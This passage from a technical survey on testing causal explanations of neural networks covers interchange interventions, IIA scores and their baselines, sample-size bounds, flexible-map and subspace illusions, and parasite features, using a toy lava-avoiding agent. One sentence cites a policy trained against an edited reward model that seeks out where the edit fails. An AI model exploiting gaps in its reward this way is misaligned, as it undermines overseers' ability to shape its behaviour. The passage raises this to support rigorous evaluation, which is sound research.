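*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in larger models that predict images. It tested DreamerV3, the transformer-based STORM, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by diffusion, on three tasks each. Each model first predicted four frames without help. At the next frame, the researchers replaced an activation with the one the same model computes from the real observation. The model then continued for eight steps without further edits, and the researchers compared the result with an unedited rollout that had the same actions and random noise.

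In one case, STORM was predicting the terrain of the platform game CoinRun. The patch raised its accuracy at the edited step from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch, compared with 61.3% without it. Both rollouts had drifted from the real game, and the patch's advantage had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 9.

Yao and colleagues chose this case because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline, so the size of its effect is not typical. Across all the CoinRun cases, the patch improved STORM's accuracy by an average of 6.17 points at the edited step and 3.35 points over the next eight. Accuracy after the edited step improved in all nine combinations of model and task. This gain shrank over longer measurement periods in five combinations and grew in the other four. In DIAMOND's predictions of Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole, it rose from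 6.00 points after one step to an average of 9.01 over eight.

The copied value also has to come from the right time step. When DreamerV3 played the survival game Crafter, using a real observation from eight steps earlier turned an average gain of 2.71 points at the edited step into a loss of 0.48.

To find out which part of the state carried the effect forward, Yao and colleagues let the edit act for one step and then restored one part to its value in the unedited rollout. In DreamerV3 and STORM, they restored either the latest code or the memory. DIAMOND has no separate memory, so they restored either its newest frame or the three frames before it. The table gives the average gain, in points, over steps 9 to 24.

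| Model and task | Nothing restored | Latest code or frame restored | Memory or earlier frames restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DreamerV3, the edit entered through the code $z_t$, but one step later almost all of its lasting effect depended on the memory $h_{t+1}$, so looking for the effect in the next code would have missed most of it. Restoring only one part of the state creates a mixed state that no ordinary run produces, which could itself do damage. That damage was probably slight here, because restoring the memory after a random edit of the same size caused a loss of only 0.15 points, compared with 1.10 after the real edit.

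### Predictions and choices

All three studies scored a world model's predicted motion or images. Liu and Chen set every action to zero in both of their studies, and Yao and colleagues used the same fixed actions with and without the patch. Because no policy selected an action from the edited state, the studies don't test what an agent chooses.

Editing the lava agent's prediction of death could change everything its world model predicts afterwards and still leave the agent's action the same. Testing the observer's remark therefore requires the policy to choose an action from the edited state. Testing a claim about the agent's path also requires the environment to respond to that action.

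## Scoring explanations that fit only partly

Under exact abstraction, a single failed swap makes the death explanation false of the network, just as a thousand failures would. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that this standard is too strict for most of science. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases but still very useful. Researchers who test explanations of networks therefore usually report a score, which depends on several choices that readers can't infer from the number alone.

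### Similarity, distribution and statistic

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by taking the exact criterion and replacing its equals sign with a measurement:

$$\text{Score} = \operatorname*{Stat}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The similarity measure Sim compares the translated state of the network with the state of the explanation after matching interventions. The intervention distribution $\mathbb{P}$ determines how often each intervention occurs. The statistic Stat combines the comparisons into one number. For IIA, Sim records whether the two outputs agree, and Stat is the mean.

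One example of a partial fit is a model that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten and then adds them. For 17 + 25 it gives 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is off by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and otherwise it matches the rounded sum exactly. The mean error is therefore 4.5, but the largest error is 10 and the median is 0, so the model can look bad or perfect depending on which statistic is used.

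The similarity measure matters as much. Suppose we score the lava agent only on whether it steps forward. The site that holds the finished choice then succeeds in all 64 swaps, because the eight it otherwise fails are all mix-ups between detouring and stopping. This measure cannot distinguish a stored choice from a prediction of death.

IIA has a similar limitation. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, it uses only the output of the high-level model, not its variables or mechanisms. Suppose the explanation is that predicted death lowers an estimate of value, which then determines the action. A swap might produce the right action without changing the estimate. IIA would count this as a success, but a measure that also compared the estimates would count it as a failure.

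### Swaps that should change nothing

The unused unit in the lava example scored 62.5%, since most swaps should leave the action unchanged. There are two simple ways to correct for this. We can score only the 24 pairs in which $D$ differs between base and source, or we can rescale the full score so that the unused unit gets 0 and a perfect site gets 1:

$$\text{Rescaled score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{IIA}_{\text{unused}}}{1 - \text{IIA}_{\text{unused}}}$$

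For the finished choice, this gives (0.875 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.67.

| Site | Correct swaps where $D$ differs | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted death | 24/24 | 1 |
| Finished choice | 18/24 | 0.67 |
| Lava detector | 12/24 | 0.33 |
| Unused unit | 0/24 | 0 |

The two corrections rank the sites in the same order but give different gaps between them. The finished choice scores 75% on the restricted pairs but only 0.67 after rescaling, because two of its failures occur when both inputs are deadly and only the side paths differ. $D$ is then the same in both runs, so the action should stay the same, but the swap turns a detour into a stop or a stop into a detour. The restricted score leaves these pairs out. The lava detector has four such failures, so its score drops further, from 50% to 0.33.

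A rescaled score can also be negative. A site that holds the side path instead of predicted death has an IIA of 38/64, which rescales to −0.08. On the restricted pairs it scores 0/24, the same as the unused unit. Researchers should therefore report the restricted score together with a separate score for the pairs in which nothing should change.

### The average and the worst case

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern score an explanation by its maximum error, whereas IIA uses the mean. Using a distance measure on states of the high-level model, they find the intervention and input for which the network and the explanation are furthest apart. If that distance is at most $\alpha$, the explanation is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction, and if $\alpha = 0$ the abstraction is exact. The researcher chooses the distance measure, since people who use the same model may care about different errors.

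For the lava agent, we might set the distance to 1 if the explanation predicts a detour when the agent stops, or the reverse, and to 10 if it is wrong about whether the agent steps forward. The mean distances are then 0.125 for the finished choice, 2.5 for the lava detector and 3.75 for the unused unit. The maximum distances are 1, 10 and 10. The maximum shows that the finished choice never leads to the more serious error, but it gives the lava detector the same score as a unit that does nothing.

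Beckers and colleagues also define measures between these extremes. One is the probability of an error above a chosen size. Another averages the error over the different ways to carry out each high-level intervention, then takes the average for the worst intervention. The lava example has two high-level interventions, setting $D$ to 0 and setting $D$ to 1, and any source with the right value can supply either. If we count every wrong action equally, the finished choice is right in all 48 swaps that set $D$ to 0 but in only 8 of the 16 that set it to 1. The lava detector is right in 40 of the swaps that set $D$ to 0 and 8 of those that set it to 1. Both score 50% on their worst intervention, although their averages over all 64 swaps are 87.5% and 75%.

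#### When a rare failure should count for more

Suppose the agent faces deadly lava in only 1% of scenes, and we draw bases and sources at that rate. $D$ then differs in about 2% of the pairs, so a unit with no effect has an IIA of 98%. Over only the swaps that set $D$ to 1, the same unit has an IIA of 1%. The mean IIA over ordinary play barely tests the death explanation, because that explanation is about the rare scenes.

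A failure near lava should therefore count for more than the mean when someone will rely on the explanation there. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input and not for others. Rare failures also matter more if something is searching for them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in which a policy trained against an edited reward model may find the situations where the edit doesn't work.

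Other rare failures deserve less weight. Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often meant to leave out unusual low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. A swap that puts a network into a state no input could produce is a little like the superheated corner, so a failure there matters less for predicting what the agent will do. A failure on an ordinary lava tile matters more, because the agent can encounter one.

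#### Worst cases in published circuits

The same 2024 study looked for worst cases in three circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly perform a task inside a language model. The researchers replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its output on another input, a kind of interchange intervention. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

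In one task, the model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave an object to someone, and it has to name the other person. Over a million pairs of inputs, the divergence between the output of the circuit for this task and that of the full model had a mean of 5.15, a 99th percentile of 9.25, and a maximum of 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for comparing years did much better, with a maximum of 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely output matched the full model's.

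These divergences depend partly on how the study paired inputs. It combined every input with every replacement input, whereas the original datasets paired inputs that differed in fewer respects.

The largest error in a sample is also an unreliable estimate of the true maximum. If one swap in 1,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 swaps contains no failures 37% of the time. High percentiles are easier to bound. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a sample of 1,049 independent draws, the 99.5th percentile has a 95% probability of being at least as large as the true 99th percentile.

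Formal verification can bound the worst case without sampling. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify an upper limit on how unfaithful an interpretable replacement for part of a language model can be under input perturbations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. A comparable guarantee for the death explanation would have to cover every swap as well as every input.

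### What a score of 70% leaves open

Pîslar and colleagues ask what we should conclude if 70% of the swaps succeed. The explanation might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of what the network does. To find out, we have to look at which swaps fail.

Researchers can score an explanation that fits only partly with an evaluation graph. Each input is a node, and the link between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the interchange intervention succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The explanation is perfect if every link has a weight of 1.

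For the lava detector, the link weights add useful detail to the IIA of 75%. The four inputs without a suit are all linked with weight 1, because $L$ and $D$ are the same without a suit. The links between deadly lava and lava with a suit all have weight 0. So the death explanation is exactly right about this site as long as the agent never wears a suit, and the failures show that the site leaves out the suit variable.

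*Bucketing the Good Apples* used such a graph to correct an explanation of GPT-2 small, which the researchers had trained to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". The first explanation contained only the final answer and had an IIA of about 78% at a site in layer 7. The graph split the inputs into those where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, so the answer was simply $o_3$, and those where it was true, so the answer was true regardless of $o_3$. The site fitted the answer within each group but not across them, which suggested that "$o_1$ and $o_2$" should be a separate variable. Adding it and repeating the procedure recovered the remaining structure.

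They also studied how Gemma-2-2B finds a name in a list of ten short descriptions, such as who filled which cup. The explanation was that the model first works out the position of the right description and then retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of prompt pairs were interchangeable in both directions. The explanation worked well when the right description was one of the first three or the last, and badly for the six in between.

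Inputs selected because their swaps succeeded are guaranteed to score high, so the way of grouping them has to be tested on new inputs. For the list task, new prompts selected by a simple rule based on position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features had 98%.

### Assigning inputs to different explanations

If an explanation works only for some inputs, another may work for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several causal models into one that divides the inputs into groups and uses a different explanation for each. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two when the first number is at most 3, start with the last two when that number is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when it is larger.

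One of the candidates is a trivial model, which leaves the intermediate steps unspecified and is therefore always faithful. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. Strength trades off against faithfulness, which is measured by IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, and assigning more inputs to substantive explanations creates more opportunities for error.

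The researcher chooses a minimum faithfulness $\lambda$, and a greedy algorithm then tries to cover as many inputs as possible:

1. Build an evaluation graph for each candidate explanation.
2. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs by their number of links. Go through them in that order and keep each one that leaves the average weight of the group's links at $\lambda$ or above.
3. Assign the largest group found in this way to its explanation.
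4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and give whatever no explanation can cover to the trivial model.

Consider a small example with eight inputs and $\lambda$ set to 0.4. The better of two explanations has an average weight of 8/28, or 0.29, over all the inputs, which is below $\lambda$. The algorithm therefore keeps only five of the inputs, which have an average weight of 0.45. The second explanation has no links among the other three, so these go to the trivial model and the strength is 5/8. Because the algorithm adds one input at a time and never removes one, it may miss a larger group.

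One experiment tested the method on GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate logical expressions. Each expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or", and may negate either value or the whole result, giving 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, at layer 10 and full faithfulness, no single explanation covered more than 50% of the inputs. Combining two of them, one about the first truth value and the other about that value after its optional negation, covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%.

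#### Coverage needs a baseline too

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a site with no effect can also cover many inputs. In the lava example, $D$ is 0 for all six safe inputs, so swaps among them should change nothing. The unused unit passes all of these swaps and gets a strength of 75% at full faithfulness.

The same reasoning applies to the logical expressions. The first truth value is true in half of the 64 inputs, and a site with no effect passes every swap within that half, which gives a strength of 50%. A second such site can cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, which brings the total to 75%. So we would expect combining any two such explanations to increase the strength from 50% to 75%, even if neither described the layer. The 88% is better evidence, since two sites with no effect could not reach it if each explanation receives one group.

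Researchers can easily fix this problem by requiring each group to include inputs with different values of the variable and scoring the swaps between those inputs separately. The lava detector would then pass on the four inputs without a suit, two of which are deadly, and the unused unit would fail.

### How many swaps a score needs

We could run all 64 swaps in the lava example, but most experiments use a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to run

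$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent swaps. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a probability of 95%, this gives $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2) = 3.689/0.005$, or 738 swaps. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

This calculation requires independent swaps. A million pairs built from 1,000 bases and 1,000 sources contain much less information than a million independent draws, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously treat them as 1,000. Restricting the score also reduces the sample size. If $D$ differs in only 24 of every 64 pairs, about 277 of 738 swaps are informative, and the margin for those is about 8 points.

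Searching for the best site requires still more swaps, because one of many sites may score well by luck. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of sites. For 100 sites, this raises the requirement from 738 to 1,659 swaps per site.

#### Checking the score while the experiment runs

The formula assumes that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. People often look at the score after a few hundred swaps and stop if they like it, which makes a lucky result more likely. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every swap, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ all the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop at any time.

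The simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, with size $n$ receiving $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so that the amounts add up to $\delta$. This widens the interval. After 738 swaps, the margin is 11 points instead of 5.

A second version is based on betting. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so we can reject the rate if the gambler gets there. For a rate of 10%, one fair bet gains 5% after every successful swap and loses 45% after every failure. If every swap succeeds, the gambler reaches 20 times the starting money after 62 swaps, because $1.05^{62}$ is about 20.6. When Asiaee tested a network against an identical copy, the betting method needed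 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 889.

#### Comparing rivals on the same swaps

Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations by testing both on the same inputs and interventions and analysing the difference for each swap. This removes much of the noise from some swaps being harder than others. In one comparison of two ways to simplify a network, the better method disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often. The simpler type of interval had a margin of 6.7 points, so the true difference might have been zero. The betting interval had a margin of 1.6 points, which ruled out zero.

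Comparing rival explanations of the same site takes especially little computation, because one run of the network tests them all. For the unit that detects lava, the death explanation and the lava-detector explanation predict the same action in 48 of the 64 swaps, so those swaps can't show which is better. The lava-detector explanation is right in all of the other 16. A researcher could use the two causal models to identify those 16 swaps and run only them.

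Choosing swaps this way changes the average, however. Asiaee corrects for this by mixing the chosen swaps with ordinary ones and weighting the results. Suppose lava is deadly in 1% of sources, and we draw half of the sources from the ordinary distribution and half from deadly scenes only. Deadly scenes then make up 50.5% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other source gets a weight of 2. The weighted average estimates the original score, and the sample includes plenty of deadly scenes to score separately. In Asiaee's experiments, this did not confirm high scores faster. In one borderline case, a sampler that concentrated on earlier failures typically needed 3,800 swaps, against 1,217 for ordinary sampling.

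### Mild and severe swaps

More data cannot remove the dependence on the intervention distribution. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256, using learned linear maps to merge the removed units into the remaining ones. Asiaee then tested whether the reduced network gave the same answer as the original after matching swaps. Each swap took two images and copied the value of each of the 256 units from one image's run to the other's with probability $p$.

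Both tests used the same networks and the same alignment. With $p = 0.1$, a swap changed about 26 units, and the two networks agreed 98.4% of the time. With $p = 0.5$, a swap changed about 128 units, and agreement fell to 55.9%.

The severity of the swaps also affected how the methods compared. With 128 units left and mild swaps, merging units scored 95.6%, while removing the units whose activity varied least scored 91.7%. With severe swaps, the two were about equal, at 48.3% and 49.3%. The choice of similarity measure also mattered more as swaps became more severe. In a separate test, scores based on the chosen digit and on the full probabilities were statistically indistinguishable at $p = 0.2$ and below, but at $p = 0.5$ they were 67.4% and 57.8%.

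The reduced network has no single true fidelity score. The 98.4% score is more relevant if we want to know what happens after small internal changes, and the 55.9% score is more relevant if we want the reduced network to replace the original under large ones. For the lava agent, we would also expect different scores from copying predicted death alone and from copying half of a layer.

### What a report of a score should state

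In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the measure they average, to give a confidence sequence as well as the score, and to say whether they chose swaps adaptively and how many sites they searched. A confidence interval cannot show whether the measure captures the right thing. *PLOT* (2026) adds that even a high IIA supports the match only on the pairs that researchers evaluated, and does not establish an exact abstraction.

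The lava example suggests that a report should also give the scores for a site with no effect, for pairs where the variable differs, and for pairs where nothing should change. It should break the results down by the value that the swap sets, since an average can hide a complete failure to make the agent turn. If the researchers left out some inputs, for example because the agent acted wrongly on them without any swap, the report should give the share left out.

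Publishing the base, source, predicted action and actual action for every swap also lets readers who care more about rare failures near lava calculate the score that matters to them.

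## Why a high score can mislead, and which controls help

An explanation can pass every swap and still be wrong about the agent. Running more swaps reduces the sampling error that Asiaee's intervals measure, but it doesn't help if the alignment itself produces the successes or if the swaps never test the case where the explanation fails.

### Maps that can fit anything

Every alignment includes a map from activations to the explanation's variables. Most researchers use rotations, but the definition of abstraction allows any reversible map. Some networks store variables in ways that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to try more flexible maps.

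Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom is too great. If we accept every reversible map, any explanation that gets the ordinary behaviour right will also pass every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we could with digital images or texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
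- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the explanation's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

We can illustrate the proof with the second lava network, whose hidden units $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ copy the inputs. We number the eight inputs from 1 to 8 and choose a map that recodes the activations for input $n$ as $(n, n, n)$, so each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. We align the explanation's middle variable with the first coordinate, then copy that coordinate's value from a run on input 7 into a run on input 2, which gives $(7, 2, 2)$.

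No ordinary run produces this triple, so nothing yet determines which activations it stands for, and we can choose ones that make the network take whatever action the explanation requires. There are 56 such mixed triples and infinitely many activation settings for each action, so we never have to reuse one. All 64 swaps then succeed. The method works equally well for predicted death, the lava detector and the stored choice, because the map is a lookup table that we have filled with the right answers.

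#### What happened in experiments

Sutter and colleagues used trainable reversible networks as maps. They first tested them on a task from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' study of DAS, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA for the two intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original study. With the flexible maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the network keeps the comparisons. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

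The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the person who receives an object, and the explanation had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The maps also aligned the explanation with two small trained models that cannot do the task.

These scores came from held-out pairs, so a routine test on new pairs did not expose the problem. It appeared in a harder test, where the sentences contained only names absent from training and the IIA was low.

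The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. According to one explanation of the object task, the network first copies the identity of the first object. This explanation's IIA stayed near 50% even with flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them because it could memorise that many answers. With 1.28 million examples, the map was too small to memorise the answers and never fitted more than 55%.

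#### Replies to the theorem

This problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores in another form. If we allow all maps, a high score is no evidence for the explanation. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a map to allow between these extremes. Those who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They proposed correcting for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, or penalising long descriptions, but never agreed on one solution.

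The simplest control is to limit the maps to rotations, and one result supports it. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while the score for rotations roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally. They note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

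In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues rely instead on their requirement that a good explanation predict behaviour in new situations. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

They also stress how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. Those maps were hard to find for the explanation about the first object, but ordinary training found near-perfect maps for the other explanations. The demand for prediction is the stronger part of the reply. If we froze the lookup table above and tested it on pits, it would fail, because it has no entry for a ninth input. The theorem allows a map that contains the right entries for pits, but a researcher who fitted the map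 without pits would have no way to find it.

#### Untrained networks as a baseline

Repeating the search on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of a score the method can produce by itself. This baseline is useful even for simple methods. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a process with four hidden states. X sorted the activations into four clusters and used the order in which the clusters appeared to estimate how the process moves between states. The table gives the error of that estimate as a KL divergence, so lower is better.

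| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, the untrained network does almost as well as the trained one, because most of the structure is already present in the symbols. The trained network's score is therefore not strong evidence that training created an internal model of the process, though it would look strong if shuffled labels were the only control. Training made a clear difference only in the second row.

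### Several explanations that fit equally well

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that an explanation can validly align with a network in more than one way.

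This is often harmless. In the first lava network, the death explanation fits the unit $h_1$ perfectly, and the stored-choice explanation fits the pair $u, w$ perfectly. Both are true, because the agent predicts death in one layer and chooses an action in the next.

The second lava network is more troublesome because two explanations fit it perfectly. The lava-detector explanation fits $g_1$, and the death explanation fits $g_1$ and $g_2$ together, though only because the map combines them. The explanations differ on whether the network has already taken the suit into account at this layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

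We can settle this case by copying $g_1$ and $g_2$ from different runs. We run the agent on a clear tile with an open side path, copy $g_1$ from a run with lava and a suit, and copy $g_2$ from a run with a clear tile and no suit. The units now hold $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 0$, and the agent takes the detour. This should not happen if the site held a single variable for predicted death, because predicted death is 0 in all three runs. The site therefore holds two separate facts that the network combines later.

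If two explanations predict the same result for every swap we can run, no score will distinguish them. We can then claim only what they share, for example that lava and the suit affect the action through this layer. A new situation may distinguish them later.

### Swaps that work through an idle pathway

A swap can also succeed by joining two parts of a network that normally have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an agent avoids lava only because going forward has low value. One of its units, $v$, is 1 in front of deadly lava or thorns and 0 otherwise. The same layer contains two other units:

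- $e$ is 1 exactly when going forward would kill the agent, but no later unit reads it.
- $q$ is 0 in every ordinary run, but later layers would respond if it changed.

The later layers compute $s = v + 2q$. The agent goes forward if $s$ is 0 or less. Otherwise it takes the detour if the side path is open and stops if it is not.

A search for predicted death could select the diagonal direction between $e$ and $q$. A distributed swap along this direction takes the difference in $e$ between source and base and writes half of it into $q$. If $D_b$ and $D_s$ are the values of predicted death in base and source, and $v_b$ is the value of $v$ in the base, then

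$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{D_s - D_b}{2}, \qquad s = v_b + D_s - D_b$$

The table shows four of these swaps with the side path open.

| Base | Source | $q$ after the swap | $s$ | Agent's action | Action in the death explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tile | Deadly lava | 0.5 | 1 | detour | detour |
| Deadly lava | Clear tile | −0.5 | 0 | forward | forward |
| Clear tile | Thorns | 0 | 0 | forward | forward |
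| Thorns | Deadly lava | 0.5 | 2 | detour | detour |

The death explanation passes every swap of this kind, including the one with thorns that we designed to separate predicted death from low value. Yet the agent never uses $e$, and if we deleted both $e$ and $q$, the agent would behave the same in every ordinary run.

#### The dispute over subspace illusions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a failure called an interpretability illusion, in which a swap combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is dormant in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a swap is unfaithful because it relies on directions that the rest of the network ignores.

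Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in directions the network ignores. Suppose two units both equal $D$ and later layers read only one of them. A search may well select the diagonal between the two, half of which the network ignores. A swap along this diagonal still copies $D$ correctly, because the unit the network reads carries $D$ in ordinary runs.

This reply is right about the criterion, but it doesn't justify the swap through $e$ and $q$, because $q$ carries predicted death only when an experimenter puts it there. Wu and colleagues also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. Changing $q$ does cause the agent to turn, so the swap shows a way to control the agent, but it doesn't show why the agent turned in an ordinary run, which is what the observer's claim was about.

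#### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that the problem can arise even when neither direction is idle. It is enough that one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the network does not ordinarily connect them. They call the resulting false variable a parasite feature.

To demonstrate this, they tested a rule that no competent language model follows, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". They used Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number correctly. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a further linear transformation to only two dimensions. Swapping the subject's gender then strongly changed the verb's number, as if the model followed the rule.

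They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction steers the output strongly enough. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. The lava agent shows why rotations are less vulnerable. If the swapped direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $e$, a swap writes $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ times the difference in $e$ into $q$, which is at most half the difference. The illusion worked only because later layers doubled $q$. A general linear map can write any multiple of the difference into $q$, so it can produce the illusion without this doubling.

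The false rule about verbs would not mislead anyone, but the second example could. When a model adds 27 and 64, it has to carry a one. If we copy in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier researchers could not locate the carry with rotations. Sutter and colleagues located it with their slightly more flexible map. This would normally count as a discovery made possible by a better method.

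Two further checks suggest that the model was not using the two dimensions they had found. Removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

For the other check, they moved runs to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For the false rule and the carry, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. They did the same for a real variable, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The lava agent has the same pattern as the false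 rule, because its ordinary runs differ in $e$ but its action changes with $q$.

An even simpler check is to copy the whole plane instead of one direction in it. In the lava agent, copying both $e$ and $q$ leaves $q$ at 0 and has no effect on the action. If copying part of a site has a larger effect than copying the whole site, the result is suspicious. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this larger effect for many trained subspaces.

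A good control for this failure is a deliberately false explanation of the same trained agent, like the rule about men and women. If the search can make that explanation pass too, passing is only weak evidence for the explanation being tested. Untrained networks are a poor control because a parasite feature needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and a trained network is likely to have more of both.

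### Interactions that single swaps miss

Most experiments change one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) identifies which explanations such experiments cannot distinguish.

Suppose the lava agent computes predicted death, $D$, and uses it to set another variable, $V$, which is 1 if going forward has low value. There are two explanations of what happens next. Either the agent turns only if $V = 1$, so that predicted death matters only through value, or it turns if $D$ or $V$ is 1, so that either is enough. We run the agent on a clear tile:

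| Intervention | $D$ | $V$ | Only value matters | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | forward | forward |
| Set $D$ to 1 and let $V$ follow | 1 | 1 | turn | turn |
| Set $V$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | turn | turn |
| Set $D$ to 1 and hold $V$ at 0 | 1 | 0 | forward | turn |

Only the last intervention, which controls both variables, distinguishes between the two explanations. In this small example, we could reach the same combination by starting from deadly lava and setting only $V$ to 0. This is another reason to run swaps in both directions. With three or more linked variables, reversing the swaps does not reach every combination.

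#### How much can stay hidden

Kadu and colleagues treat an explanation as a formula that predicts the output from the activations at the chosen sites. Let $a$ be the activation at an upstream site, with ordinary value $a_0$, and let $b$ be the activation at a downstream site. Suppose the connection is affine, so that $b = ma + c$ unless someone intervenes on $b$. Now consider the term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

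The second bracket is 0 if we change only the upstream site, and the first is 0 if we change only the downstream site. We could therefore add any multiple of this term to the formula without changing its prediction for any single swap. In the lava table, the term is $D(V - D)$, which is 0 in the first three rows and −1 in the last.

A cubic formula in two activations has 10 coefficients, and single swaps can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, so 3 of the class's 10 dimensions (30.0%) remain undetermined. For $k$ sites, there are $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, and single swaps determine $3k + 1$ combinations. With five sites, 40 of 56 dimensions (71.4%) remain undetermined. These percentages describe a mathematical class of formulas, so they don't mean that 71.4% of the explanations a researcher would seriously propose are untestable.

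If the connection normalises its input, the simplest hidden term has degree 5. If it uses a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term stays completely hidden.

Trained networks do not follow these idealised formulas exactly. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models and found no cubic interaction that single swaps missed entirely. But single swaps often gave weak evidence. In 171 of the runs, the mean-square signal of the interaction that the connection predicts was more than ten times as large when they changed both sites together.

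#### The four-point test

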